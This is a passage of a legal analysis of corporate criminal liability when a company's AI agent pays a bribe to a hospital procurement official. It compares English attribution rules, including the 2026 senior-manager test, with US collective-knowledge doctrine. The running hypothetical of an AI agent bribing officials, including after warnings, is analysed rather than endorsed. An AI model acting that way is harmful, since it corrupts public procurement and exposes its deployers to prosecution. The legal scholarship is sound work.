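The High Court's *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018) gave large companies strong protection. During the 2008 banking crisis, Barclays raised billions of pounds from investors, including Qatar, to avoid a government bailout. It told the market in June that these investors would receive a commission of 1.5%. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) alleged that Qatar had insisted on 3.25%, and that Barclays had disguised the difference as a £42 million fee for advisory services. The one-page agreement did not specify the services. A second advisory agreement later that year was for £280 million.

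The case concerned the states of mind of John Varley, the chief executive, Chris Lucas, the finance director, and Roger Jenkins, a senior investment banker. All the accused executives denied dishonesty, and none was convicted. The High Court had to decide only whether Barclays would be guilty if the SFO's allegations were all true.

Lord Justice Davis held that the executives' conduct would not make Barclays guilty. They had wide freedom to negotiate with Qatar, but to be the bank's directing mind for the deal, they would have needed "entire autonomy" to conclude it. The board and one of its committees had kept the power to approve the fundraising. The committee saw a draft of the first advisory agreement with no price in it and never saw the second agreement. On the SFO's own account, the executives had deceived the people who made the decision. Davis also found it extraordinary that, on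 the SFO's argument, Barclays would still have been guilty of conspiracy if the committee had discovered the scheme and stopped it.

The alleged scheme resembles the tender case because both involve a payment nominally for vague services but actually for something else. If the supplier's board had to approve every large contract, the supplier would argue that a senior manager who wanted the official paid was not its directing mind, just as Varley was not Barclays'. But the SFO had tied its fraud charges to the published fundraising documents, which the committee controlled. Bribery is complete once someone offers or makes the payment, regardless of who approves the contract afterwards. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the relevant function was hiring and paying consultants. If the board had given the manager full control of that function, *Barclays* would help the supplier much less.

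Critics of *Tesco* say that it favours large companies, whose boards are furthest from daily business. Davis saw some force in this, but replied that large companies have to delegate and do not usually do so to escape prosecution. He also thought the rule offered some certainty, though for prosecutors this meant they could be reasonably sure that a large company would be hard to convict.

### The senior-manager test

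Parliament first widened the rule for economic crimes. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty if a senior manager committed a listed offence within his actual or apparent authority. Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, called the section part of Parliament's first significant change to the common law on this subject. The section took effect on 26 December 2023, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

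Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* repealed section 196 and extended the same test to every offence from 29 June 2026. The 2023 change mattered much more for bribery, which was already on the list of economic crimes. If the supplier's AI agent paid the official in early 2026, prosecutors would rely on section 196, almost certainly with the same result as under section 250.

A senior manager is an individual who plays "a significant role" either in making decisions about how "the whole or a substantial part" of the organisation's activities "are to be managed or organised", or in managing or organising the whole or a substantial part of those activities. A strategy director who decides how the sales division should work could meet the first description, and the person who runs it day to day could meet the second.

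*The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, says that the test looks at real managerial influence and could include regional managers, heads of divisions and senior project managers. A person's job title therefore does not settle whether they meet it. Nobody yet knows how large a "substantial part" must be. A single hospital tender is probably not a substantial part of a multinational's activities, but it could be most of a small supplier's business that year.

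The manager must also act within "the actual or apparent scope of their authority". No company authorises bribery, so the section would have little effect if read literally. In *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, Horder quotes government guidance on the earlier provision, under which it is enough that the act was of a type the manager could undertake, or that someone in that position ordinarily would. A finance director who lies about the accounts acts within his authority because making statements about the accounts is his job. By the same reasoning, a senior manager who sets an AI agent's goal and budget acts within his authority, even if he hopes the agent will bribe someone.

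Under the statute, the manager needs authority for that type of act but not the final say over the deal, which is the sharpest departure from *Barclays*. As chief executive, Varley would clearly have been a senior manager, and negotiating with investors was part of his job. If section 250 had been in force and the SFO had been able to prove that he committed fraud, the committee's ignorance would not have protected the bank.

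Finally, the senior manager must satisfy every element of an offence, including the state of mind. It matters less that software sent the money, because English law generally treats someone who deliberately uses a tool to commit a crime as having committed it himself. But a manager who only gave the AI agent a lawful goal would deny that he had used it to pay a bribe.

Under section 250, a company is not guilty if all the conduct took place outside the United Kingdom and the company would have committed no offence by doing the same thing itself. This exception would not help a British supplier, because the Bribery Act applies to British companies wherever they pay the bribe.

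### Could an AI agent be a senior manager?

Suppose the supplier replaced its head of sales with an AI agent that chose which tenders to enter, set the prices and hired the consultants. The agent would be doing a senior manager's work, but it would not be "an individual". The Act doesn't define that word, but British statutes normally use "individual" for a human being and "person" to cover companies as well.

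Section 248 of the same Act also supports this reading. It allows ministers to make rules about the use of AI services "for the commission or facilitation" of certain crimes, and the duties would fall on the companies that provide those services. Parliament therefore treated AI as something that people use to commit crimes, only two sections before the senior-manager test. This is not conclusive, because Parliament copied the definition of a senior manager almost word for word from the 2023 Act. But it would be odd for a court to decide that "individual" included software when the Act does not say so.

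A court that did so would also face the same problem as under respondeat superior. Software cannot commit an offence, so there would be no offence for section 250 to attribute to the company.

But AI agents might change which humans count as senior managers. If a mid-level employee supervises AI agents that handle most of a supplier's tenders, he may play a significant role in organising a substantial part of its business, whatever his title and however few people report to him. Horder points out that the definition could cover anyone from an unpaid spouse who takes bookings and keeps the accounts of a family business to the effective head of a multinational. A supplier that replaced a fifty-person sales department with one employee and some software could therefore make that employee a senior manager for the purposes of criminal law.

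### What remains of the common-law rule

Section 250 repeals the 2023 provisions that it replaces but leaves the common-law identification doctrine in place. Paul Hastings' *Spotlight expansion of corporate criminal liability under the economic crime* described section 196 as an alternative to the doctrine, and Ashfords' *A new era of corporate criminal liability* (2026) calls section 250 an additional tool for prosecutors.

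Prosecutors will seldom need the older rule for new bribery cases, because a company's directing mind will nearly always also be a senior manager. The exceptions are people with full control of one transaction but little part in running the company. In *El Ajou v Dollar Land Holdings*, a civil case that the High Court discussed in *Barclays*, a non-executive chairman took no active part in general management, but the board had left him in full control of a deal involving the proceeds of fraud. The Court of Appeal attributed his knowledge to the company. Someone like him might not be a senior manager under section 250, but could still be the directing mind for the deal.

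A similar argument is possible if the board gave the sales employee complete control of the hospital tender. But he would need to hold some of the board's management functions and exercise them without instructions from anyone, and most employees who set up an AI agent for their employer take instructions from a boss.

### A special rule for AI agents?

If prosecutors could rely only on the AI agent's purpose, their best authority would be *Meridian*. They could argue that Parliament plainly meant the Bribery Act to apply to companies, and that a company could defeat that aim if it avoided guilt by letting software decide whom to pay. The court should therefore, they could say, create a special rule that treats the AI agent's purpose as the company's. In *Meridian*, Lord Hoffmann attributed to the company the knowledge of the managers who had authority to buy the shares, even though the board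 knew nothing. The supplier's AI agent had authority to make the payment without anyone's approval, whereas Varley needed a committee's.

Hoffmann's general view of companies in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v The Securities Commission Co* also helps the case for guilt. If a company's mind is only what the rules of attribution make it, a rule could in principle attribute software's decisions to the company.

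*Meridian* differs from the tender case because Koo and Ng undoubtedly knew about the shares. The Privy Council had only to decide whether their knowledge belonged to the company. In the tender case a court would first have to recognise a corrupt purpose in software and then attribute it to the supplier, and *Meridian* helps only with attribution. It matters less that Hoffmann considered only humans when he asked "whose" state of mind should count, since nobody in 1995 was asking him about AI agents.

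It is also hard to show that the usual rules would defeat Parliament's intention. The Bribery Act already has a separate offence for companies that fail to prevent bribery, and when Parliament considered in 2023 and 2026 whose crimes should count as a company's, it chose those of individuals. Parliament has also adapted an offence to machines before. The Fraud Act 2006 says that a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a device, "with or without human intervention". The Bribery Act has no equivalent rule for a machine that pays a bribe.

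English criminal courts have been reluctant to use *Meridian* even for human employees. In *R v St Regis Paper Co*, the technical manager of a paper mill had got others to falsify environmental records. According to The National Archives' copy of the judgment, the prosecution said that he reported to nobody at the mill on technical matters. The Court of Appeal still refused to create a special rule attributing his intention to the company. Davis also refused to create a special rule in *Barclays*, because nothing in the policy of the Fraud Act justified it. He concluded that the criminal courts had "eschewed" the broader approach of some civil judges.

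The possibility is not quite closed, because in *R v A Ltd*, which Davis followed, the Court of Appeal kept an exception for offences whose legislation points to a broader rule of attribution. A future court might use it for an offence that resembles the one in *Meridian*, such as failing to report a transaction that the company's software had recorded. A court is much less likely to use it for bribery, because bribery is a serious crime of intent and Parliament has already provided other ways to prosecute companies for it.

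### Criticism and use of the 2026 reform

Most critics think section 250 is too broad. Horder wrote his examples before Parliament passed the clause, but Slaughter and May report that it passed unchanged, so the examples still apply. A senior manager who speeds down a motorway to close a deal for the company could make the company guilty of speeding. If a senior manager who is already married goes through a marriage ceremony with a business rival to bring the two firms together, the company might be guilty of bigamy.

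Horder also thinks the authority test belongs in private law, where it protects outsiders who reasonably rely on what a company's representative appears able to do. If a managing director may order no more than £500 of goods, a seller who does not know about the limit can still enforce a larger order. Horder sees no reason why that seller's expectations should determine whether the company committed a crime. An official who takes a bribe has an even weaker claim to the law's protection than an innocent seller.

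Another complaint is that the crime need not benefit the company. Slaughter and May contrast this with American law and note that a company could be guilty of a fraud in which a senior manager stole from it. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) makes the same point. This matters less for foreign bribery, because section 6 of the Bribery Act already requires the manager to have meant to gain business, which in the tender case would be business for the supplier.

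Hargreaves (2026) explains in *Section 250* that a company is liable however good its compliance system is, which could matter a great deal. Suppose the supplier required human approval for unusual payments, and the senior manager switched that control off so that the AI agent could pay the official. If he committed bribery, the supplier would be guilty too. Its precautions would not be a defence, though they might persuade prosecutors that a trial was not in the public interest.

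Horder would prefer a general offence of failing to prevent crimes, with a defence for companies that had reasonable procedures. For deliberate crimes, he would also require an intention to benefit the company. But this offence would not cover the unforeseen payment either if it still required a crime by an employee or another associated person.

Prosecutors had brought no proceedings under the new test in section 196 by 22 May 2026, almost two and a half years after it took effect, according to Slaughter and May. Section 250 applies only to conduct since 29 June, so a case under it would have had to move unusually quickly to reach a court by December. The first bribery case may never reach trial, because English prosecutors can offer a deferred prosecution agreement for bribery. Under such an agreement, they suspend the charge while the company pays a penalty and meets other conditions.

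### The tender case in an English court

The following answers assume that the supplier is a large British company and that the AI agent made the payment after 29 June 2026.

| Version | Guilty under the common-law rule? | Guilty under the senior-manager test? |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen payment | No | No |
| Sales employee | Almost certainly not | No, unless his real influence makes him a senior manager |
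| Senior manager | Only if the board gave him full control of such payments | Yes, if he committed bribery |
| Scattered facts | No | No |
| Ignored warning | Unlikely, even if he committed bribery, unless he had full control | Only if ignoring the warning makes him guilty of bribery |

The two countries differ most clearly over the sales employee. His purpose makes the supplier guilty in an American federal court, but in England he is usually too junior for his purpose to count as the company's, and prosecutors would have to rely on the offence of failing to prevent bribery. In the scattered-facts version, the engineer, the clerk and the salesman are probably all too junior as well. Even if all three were senior enough, it would not help prosecutors, because none of them committed bribery and English courts do not combine several people's states of mind into one guilty mind.

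Where a senior manager wanted the official paid, the statute has removed most of the protection that *Barclays* gave large companies. His lawyers can no longer rely on the argument that a committee had the final say, so they would concentrate on whether he committed bribery at all.

The manager who ignored the warning has a better argument, because strongly suspecting that the AI agent might pay the official is not the same as intending to influence the official. If a jury accepts that, the manager has not committed the section 6 offence, and the supplier cannot be guilty of it through him, however senior he is.

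## Can scattered knowledge add up to corrupt intent?

Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, an American court might treat the supplier as knowing everything that the engineer, the clerk and the salesman knew between them. But it would almost certainly not find collective intent, meaning a corrupt purpose that none of the three had. Lawyers sometimes confuse the two, partly because of a well-known case about a bank in Boston.

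### The customer with several cheques

On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough handed a teller at a Bank of New England branch between two and four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days, but the bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies, and the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987).

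The crime was a "willful" failure to report, so prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew about the reporting requirement and specifically intended to break the law. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any single employee had learned on the job, and also the sum of what all its employees had learned there. If employees A, B and C each knew a different part of the requirement, "the bank knows them all".

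The bank objected that this let the jury convict it merely for having poor internal communications. Judge Bownes, writing for the appeals court, replied that large companies split their duties, and the knowledge that goes with them, into small parts. He thought an instruction to combine that knowledge was "not only proper but necessary".

The judge's instructions on intent were different. She told the jurors that the bank had acted wilfully if one of its employees had, or if the bank as an organisation had been "flagrantly indifferent" to its obligations. She did not tell them that they could combine several employees' innocent states of mind into an intent to break the law.

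### What the head teller knew

Later writers on the case often say that nobody at the bank knew enough to be guilty. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) says that individual tellers cashed the cheques separately, and that no employee knew both the reporting limit and that the withdrawals exceeded it. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Elliott's essay for the University of Chicago Law Review, also says that McDonough used a different teller for each transaction.

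The court's opinion gives different facts. McDonough presented all his cheques to one teller on each visit. Two head tellers, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella, knew about his withdrawals and about the bank's reporting rules. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once deliberately avoided filing a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

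If Wong was right, Murphy had all the knowledge and intent the crime required, and the bank was guilty under ordinary respondeat superior. For this reason, Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, doubt that the outcome depended on adding up knowledge. The case is therefore much weaker authority than its reputation suggests, because the court did not need the doctrine people cite it for.

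Murphy's decision does not explain the whole verdict, because Wong described one occasion and the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. Bownes also pointed to evidence that employees had speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected that he was avoiding the reporting rules. Because they had so many reasons for suspicion, he thought a jury could treat their failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable as flagrant indifference.

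The case therefore gives prosecutors some support for convicting a company that ignored a legal duty, even without proof that one employee meant to break the law every time. But Bownes took this standard from decisions about "federal regulatory statutes", where indifference can count as wilfulness, whereas bribery requires more than indifference.

### Sick drivers and a $100 fine

Bownes borrowed much of his reasoning from *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc.*, a 1974 case about lorry drivers. Federal rules banned haulage companies from letting a driver work when illness made it unsafe. To reduce absenteeism at its depot in Winchester, Virginia, T.I.M.E.-D.C. began sending "unexcused absence" letters to drivers who called in sick. It relied on word of mouth to tell them that a doctor's note would cancel the letter.

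In September 1972 the wife of a driver named Nail told the dispatcher that her husband had hurt his back. In October the wife of a driver named Brown reported that he had an ear infection. Both men asked to go back on duty after the dispatcher mentioned the letter. Brown drove 110 miles before he became too ill to continue.

Judge Dalton acquitted the company over Nail but convicted it over Brown and fined it $100. The dispatcher had heard about both illnesses. By the time Brown drove, the drivers' union had filed a grievance about the letters, so the company had notice that its policy might be pressuring sick men to work. Dalton combined that notice with what the dispatcher knew, and said that a company could not escape liability by arguing that no single employee had held all the information and understood its importance.

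Dalton still had to find that the company acted wilfully, which was fairly easy under this regulation. He explained that when an act is wrong only because a rule forbids it, a company can act wilfully by being "plainly indifferent" to the rule. But for offences involving "turpitude", acting wilfully generally means acting with an evil purpose or criminal intent. Bribery plainly involves turpitude, so a prosecutor who cited Dalton on collective knowledge would be citing a judge who thought indifference was not enough for such offences.

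### Why intent does not add up

Courts became much more cautious when a case depended on a guilty state of mind. In *First Equity Corp. v. Standard & Poor's Corp.* (1988), investors sued the publisher for fraud, saying its description of some Pan American Airways bonds had led them to expect interest when they converted the bonds into shares. Some of the publisher's employees had allegedly read the description the same way, while others understood that the airline would pay no interest. The investors argued that these employees collectively had no idea what the description meant, so the company had published it recklessly.

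Judge Mukasey rejected the argument. He accepted that a company can have the collective knowledge of its employees, but not that it can have a culpable state of mind "possessed by no single employee". He cited as an example *Kern Oil*, a 1986 decision about a buyer that had paid more than its contract allowed. The buyer's accounting department knew the price paid, and its legal department knew the maximum price. The Ninth Circuit held that combining these facts did not make the overpayment knowing and voluntary.

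*Kern Oil* is close to the tender case. The clerk knew about a payment, and the salesman knew the fact that made it improper. The supplier's lawyers would argue that the supplier, like the oil buyer, had both facts within the company but did not knowingly make an improper payment.

In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York, Inc.*, Judge DuBois (1990) applied the same distinction to a crime, two years after *First Equity*. An undercover agent had brought $81,695 in cash to the bank in a suitcase and asked its chairman, Vinko Mir, to keep his name off the cash transaction reports. The jury acquitted Mir but convicted the bank of conspiring to defraud the government by filing false reports. The bank argued that nobody was left whose intent could make it guilty.

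DuBois wrote that employees' knowledge can be aggregated but that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly", so at least one person at the bank had to have meant to join the conspiracy. He upheld the bank's conviction because there was enough evidence against Mir, who had been acquitted, and against the bank's president, a vice-president and its supervisor of accounting. He noted that most federal appeals courts agree that an employee's acquittal does not clear the company, because the jury may have been lenient. An employee's acquittal would therefore not necessarily prevent the supplier's conviction, but prosecutors would still need evidence that somebody had the required intent.

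DuBois cited *Kern Oil* as an example of a court combining employees' knowledge, although Mukasey had cited it as a case where the court refused to treat an overpayment as knowing. The law on collective knowledge is somewhat inconsistent even where judges agree about intent.

The best-known criticism of aggregation comes from a civil case, the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The government had sued one of its contractors under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for public money. "Knowingly" in that statute includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, a much lower standard than corrupt purpose. According to Gibson Dunn (2011), the appeals court threw out a $6.49 million verdict and ordered a new trial because the judge had instructed the jury on collective knowledge.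 The court objected to letting the government prove a guilty state of mind by "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from officials who might never have had contact with one another.

If combining innocent pieces of knowledge does not prove even a reckless claim for money, it is unlikely to prove an intention to corrupt an official. The decision concerned one civil statute and binds only courts that apply federal law in Washington, D.C. But state courts in Massachusetts have adopted a similar limit in criminal cases. Nyquist and colleagues report that prosecutors there may combine employees' knowledge when an offence requires only knowledge, but not when it requires intent or recklessness.

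Even the basic collective knowledge doctrine has uncertain support. Elliott says most federal appeals courts have adopted it, while Diamantis says most are unfriendly to it. Both descriptions are possible because courts so seldom use the doctrine.

### The two PG&E instructions

The case that came closest to collective intent followed a 2010 gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno, California. Prosecutors accused the pipeline's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), of knowingly and wilfully breaking safety rules. They told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that it could consider "the actions of all of its employees" and did not need to find one guilty individual.

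PG&E asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that no court had ever established a company's intent by combining that of its employees. In December 2015 Judge Thelton Henderson refused. He said the grand jury could consider whether employees' knowing disregard of a duty, taken together, showed that PG&E wilfully violated it, and that prosecutors had not asked it to aggregate innocent pieces of information. He was also applying a standard lenient to prosecutors, because a judge can dismiss charges over a mistake before the grand jury only if the mistake prejudiced the defendant.

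In July 2016, Henderson instead told the trial jury to find that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had done so. The jury convicted PG&E of several safety violations and of obstructing an investigation. The Department of Justice announced that the company had wilfully failed to correct pipeline records it knew were inaccurate or incomplete.

Soon afterwards, Solow's *What Does A Corporation Have to "Know" To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* described the result as a conviction based on collective knowledge. Nyquist and colleagues dispute this kind of reading, and the final instruction strongly supports them. A jury that followed it must have thought somebody at PG&E acted wilfully, even if it did not identify that person in its verdict.

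The older cases on which Henderson relied in 2015, including *T.I.M.E.-D.C.*, have three features in common, according to Nyquist and colleagues:

- A regulation required the company to do something, such as keep sick drivers off the road.
- Courts had interpreted "willfully" to include reckless disregard or plain indifference.
- The facts suggested that the company had deliberately disregarded the requirement, and had not just made an innocent or careless mistake.

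A bribery charge lacks two of the three features, the regulatory duty and the weak form of wilfulness. Prosecutors might show the third, that the supplier deliberately disregarded warnings about the AI agent.

### Why English courts do not aggregate

English courts refused to combine several people's faults to establish a company's guilt, even after two disasters. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and nobody checked them. Relatives of the dead argued that mistakes by several people could together make the ferry company guilty of manslaughter. In *R v HM Coroner for East Kent, ex parte Spooner*, reported in 1989, Lord Justice Bingham rejected the argument. He reasoned that evidence against one defendant cannot strengthen the case against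 another, and that prosecutors must likewise prove a company's guilt with evidence that properly counts against it.

In 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Prosecutors charged the operator, Great Western Trains, with manslaughter by gross negligence. They argued that they did not need to find a guilty individual, because this offence does not depend on what a defendant was thinking. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 2 of 1999)*, the Court of Appeal held that they still had to identify a person who was guilty of the offence and whose guilt counted as the company's own.

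Neither case involved bribery, but both make aggregation harder in a bribery case. A court that will not add up several people's carelessness has even less reason to turn several people's innocent knowledge into a corrupt purpose. Parliament changed the rule for manslaughter in 2007 by creating an offence based on how a company's senior management ran its activities, but it has made no similar change for bribery.

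English courts' refusal to add up employees' knowledge matters when the relevant facts are scattered among them, because one form of the UK's general bribery offence requires only that the payer know or believe that accepting the money would be improper. If the courts did combine that knowledge, prosecutors might have a plausible case under that provision. American courts sometimes do combine it, but American bribery statutes also require a purpose.

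### The Justice Department's position

American prosecutors are unlikely to test collective intent soon. In guidelines on the FCPA dated 9 June 2025, the Justice Department told them to focus on individuals who committed crimes and "not attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". The next day Matthew Galeotti, who then led the department's Criminal Division, said FCPA enforcement should concentrate on individual misconduct instead of "collective knowledge theories".

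Galeotti and Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, went further at a conference in December 2025. According to Nyquist and colleagues, they said prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they could also charge an individual whose conduct could fairly be attributed to the company. Galeotti accepted that there might be exceptions, but said the department did not want to punish companies for knowledge scattered among their staff.

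In its December 2026 guidance on AI, the department likewise looks for responsible personnel with the required state of mind.

Nyquist and colleagues think the policy may change little in court, because judges had already kept the doctrine narrow. It could matter more in settlement talks, where prosecutors can press an untested theory without persuading a judge. The 2025 policy would have made it harder for prosecutors to justify their 2010 settlement with Barclays, which involved no individual charges.

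A later administration could abandon the policy. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so they could still charge a December 2026 payment in late 2031, well after the next presidential term begins.

### What would the supplier know?

If prosecutors still charged the supplier under the FCPA's rule for payments through third parties, and the court accepted the collective knowledge doctrine, prosecutors would first have to show that each employee's information counts as the company's knowledge.

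| Employee | Information | When it might not count |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The AI agent had made payments like this in testing | If the tests used a different model or different instructions, they show only a general risk |
| Clerk | The supplier was paying a firm a $40,000 "consulting fee" | If the clerk saw the invoice only after the payment, the knowledge came too late |
| Salesman | The procurement official owned the firm | If he heard this from a friend and not through his work, it is not the supplier's knowledge |

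If all three facts count, the supplier knew that it was paying the firm, that the official owned the firm, and that its AI agent had made similar payments before. That does not automatically mean the supplier knew it was paying the official, because somebody would have had to connect the clerk's fact with the salesman's.

Diamantis thinks that courts overlook the step of drawing a conclusion from separate facts. In his example, tellers at two branches of a bank each give the same customer $5,500 in cash, and a third employee knows that the bank must report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. Pooling what the employees know gives the bank three separate facts, but it does not know that it must file a report unless someone also recognises that the customer is the same and adds up the withdrawals. A court that treats a company as knowing everything it could have worked out would be punishing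 it for failing to draw the conclusion, which is closer to negligence than to knowledge.

Diamantis would instead ask how much effort it would take a company to manage the information, and how obvious the conclusion would be to similar companies. Under that test, the supplier might well have known it was paying the official. Comparing a payee's owners with the officials judging a bid takes little work, and a company that sells to state hospitals has good reason to do it. The engineer's test results would be harder to use, since people elsewhere in the company might not have understood what they meant for this tender.

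The supplier could have the knowledge that the third-party rule requires, but prosecutors would still have to prove that it acted corruptly. Their best argument would be that a jury would readily infer a corrupt purpose if a human sales representative had known the same facts and paid, so it should infer the same about the company.

The inference works for the representative because he had the facts in mind when he decided to pay, and they explain his decision. Nobody at the supplier made the payment while knowing all three facts, so the combined knowledge does not explain why the money went to that firm. The clerk saw an ordinary invoice, and the salesman may not have known about any payment. Even if one employee had known everything, like the accountant who released the money only because the invoice was due, she might not have wanted to influence anyone.

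The AI agent may have put the facts together itself, but whether a company knows what its software has worked out is a separate question from whether its employees' knowledge can be combined.

### Keeping the facts apart on purpose

The supplier's case is much weaker if somebody deliberately kept the three employees apart, because courts do not want companies to escape guilt by dividing work among offices. In *Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River*, a 2003 civil case that Nyquist and colleagues discuss, the Fourth Circuit refused to require a single guilty actor. It feared that companies would set up separate offices only to sign certificates for government contracts, staffed by people who knew nothing about the work. But the court also refused to let a jury combine pieces of innocent knowledge into guilty knowledge.

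In the Science Applications case, the D.C. Circuit likewise left open the possibility of suing a contractor whose structure had kept it from learning that its claims were false, since the contractor might then have acted in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. Either state of mind is enough under the False Claims Act, but is not the same as wanting to influence an official.

In the tender case, the result would depend on why the facts were kept apart. Suppose the head of sales read the engineer's test results and ordered that nobody in sales or accounts should see them. If he did this so that nobody would stop the AI agent from bribing officials, prosecutors could rely on his purpose under respondeat superior and would not need to combine what different employees knew. If he only wanted to protect confidential test data, his order would not show a guilty state of mind.

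He might also have wanted to spare the company an uncomfortable discovery, without caring whether officials received money. Although this looks like wilful blindness, Diamantis points out that the doctrine fits badly, because it applies to a person who avoids learning something himself, and this manager kept other people from learning it. According to Elliott, it is also hard to call the company itself wilfully blind, because under collective knowledge it already knows the facts it would have to be avoiding. Even if a court ignored both problems, wilful blindness would ordinarily replace only the missing knowledge.

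AI agents make this problem more common because they can separate the facts without anyone intending to. A human sales representative who arranged the $40,000 payment would have chosen the firm, known who owned it and handled the invoice, so one person would have had most of the relevant facts. When the supplier gives that job to an AI agent, each of the remaining employees sees only part of it. The company then gets the protection that the Fourth Circuit feared companies would gain from separate certifying offices, even if it bought the software only to save money.

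Diamantis argues that the ordinary rule gives companies a reason to leave information scattered, because prosecutors must find one employee who knows enough. His argument supports changing the law on corporate knowledge more strongly than it supports pretending that a company had corrupt intent, since a badly informed company and a corrupt one should be convicted of different offenses.

### Leaving the AI agent running

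Prosecutors would have a stronger argument if the supplier had received warnings and done nothing. Suppose the AI agent had already paid two other officials, and the supplier's auditors had reported both payments to several departments. Each department assumed another would deal with the problem, and the supplier left the agent running.

*T.I.M.E.-D.C.* is the best precedent for treating these warnings as important. The court convicted the haulage company over the second sick driver who went to work but not the first, and the main difference was the notice the company had received in between. If a regulation required the supplier to stop its software from paying officials, and punished wilful violations, a court might well convict the supplier on the same reasoning.

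For bribery, the warnings show that the supplier tolerated a serious risk. A prosecutor could reply that a company which keeps both the software and the contracts the software wins has effectively adopted bribery as a sales method. That is a persuasive description of the company's behaviour, but it blurs the difference between accepting a risk and wanting the result. Departments that each expect another to act have been careless or reckless, but none of them has decided that officials should be paid.

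The argument is stronger if a particular manager read the auditors' reports and kept the AI agent running because its payments were winning contracts. Prosecutors might also find a written policy of leaving the agent on as long as it met its sales targets. Nyquist and colleagues suggest that the department may try to prove a company's own guilty state of mind from its policies. But people write and approve policies. If one of them adopted this policy to keep the payments going, a court could attribute that person's purpose to the supplier under ordinary respondeat superior.

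The supplier's conduct after the payment could also be evidence of its intent. In *Bank of New England*, investigators told the bank on 7 August 1984 that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had time to report his last one, from 31 July, but did not. Bownes allowed the jury to consider this later conduct as evidence of the bank's earlier state of mind. Similarly, if a manager learned that the official owned the firm, told the clerk to keep quiet and asked the AI agent to find more consultants like it, he would have trouble convincing a jury that the first payment had surprised him. But if he had known nothing about that payment until after it was made, his reaction would not mean that he had intended it.

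## Can the corrupt intent lie in the decision to deploy the agent?

If the person who deployed the AI agent wanted an official paid, a prosecutor can rely on that purpose even though he left the details, including whom to pay, to the agent. If he only suspected that the agent might pay someone, or never thought about it, his decision to deploy it usually proves something less than bribery.

Prosecutors would also have to connect the deployer's state of mind to a payment made weeks later to an official he may never have heard of.

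### What the deployer might have been thinking

Suppose the deployer had one of these thoughts when he started the AI agent.

| State of mind | The deployer's thought | American bribery offences | Bribery Act, section 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "I want it to pay the official." | Enough | Enough |
| Virtual certainty | "It is bound to pay him, though I'd rather it didn't." | Proves knowledge, and a jury might infer purpose | A jury may find intention |
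| Wilful blindness | "It will very probably pay him, so I won't read the test results." | May prove knowledge, but not purpose | Not enough |
| Recklessness | "It might pay him, but I'll take the chance." | Not enough | Not enough |
| Negligence | He never thinks about officials at all. | Not enough | Not enough |

The case is easy when the deployer wants the payment made. Section 6 covers him even if he hoped only that a fee would make the official friendlier, because, as the Fraud Advisory Panel's *Bribery Act* (2020) notes, the section doesn't require an intention to make the official act improperly.

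It is harder to classify a deployer who is sure that the AI agent will pay the official but would rather it didn't. Suppose the supplier rehearses the tender fifty times in a closed copy of its systems, and the agent pays the official every time. The deployer dislikes bribery but starts the agent anyway because the deadline is close.

English murder cases have addressed when a person can be found to intend a result he did not want. In the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that it could still find the necessary intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords quashed the murder conviction and substituted manslaughter, because awareness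 of a substantial risk shows only recklessness. For a jury to find that he intended an injury he did not want, he must have foreseen it as virtually certain.

Judges have disagreed about whether such foresight is intention or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn wrote in *Woollin* that a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result". But the Court of Appeal said in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003) that *Woollin* had not laid down a rule of substantive law, according to a summary by the LCCSA, a London association of criminal solicitors. On that view, jurors may, but need not, find that the deployer intended a result he foresaw as virtually certain.

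Prosecutors would face two further problems in a bribery case. First, Lord Steyn was considering only murder, and he said that "intent" does not necessarily mean the same thing throughout the criminal law. Second, section 6 requires an intention to influence the official. The rehearsals made the payment virtually certain, but not the influence, because an official can take the money and still award the contract to someone else.

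The deployer's reason for starting the AI agent may count against him more than *Woollin* does. He wants the contract. If he believes the AI agent will win it by paying the official, the payment is part of how he expects to get it, and a person who pursues an end normally intends the means. An American jury could infer a corrupt purpose in the same way. He has a better defence if he thought the supplier's bid would win on merit and the payment would be unnecessary.

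The House of Lords accepted a narrow definition of intention partly because killers who fell outside it could still be convicted of manslaughter. Bribery has no equivalent lesser offence for individuals. A deployer commits no offence under the Bribery Act if they did not intend the bribe and did not know or believe that the official would be acting improperly by taking the money.

### Choosing not to look

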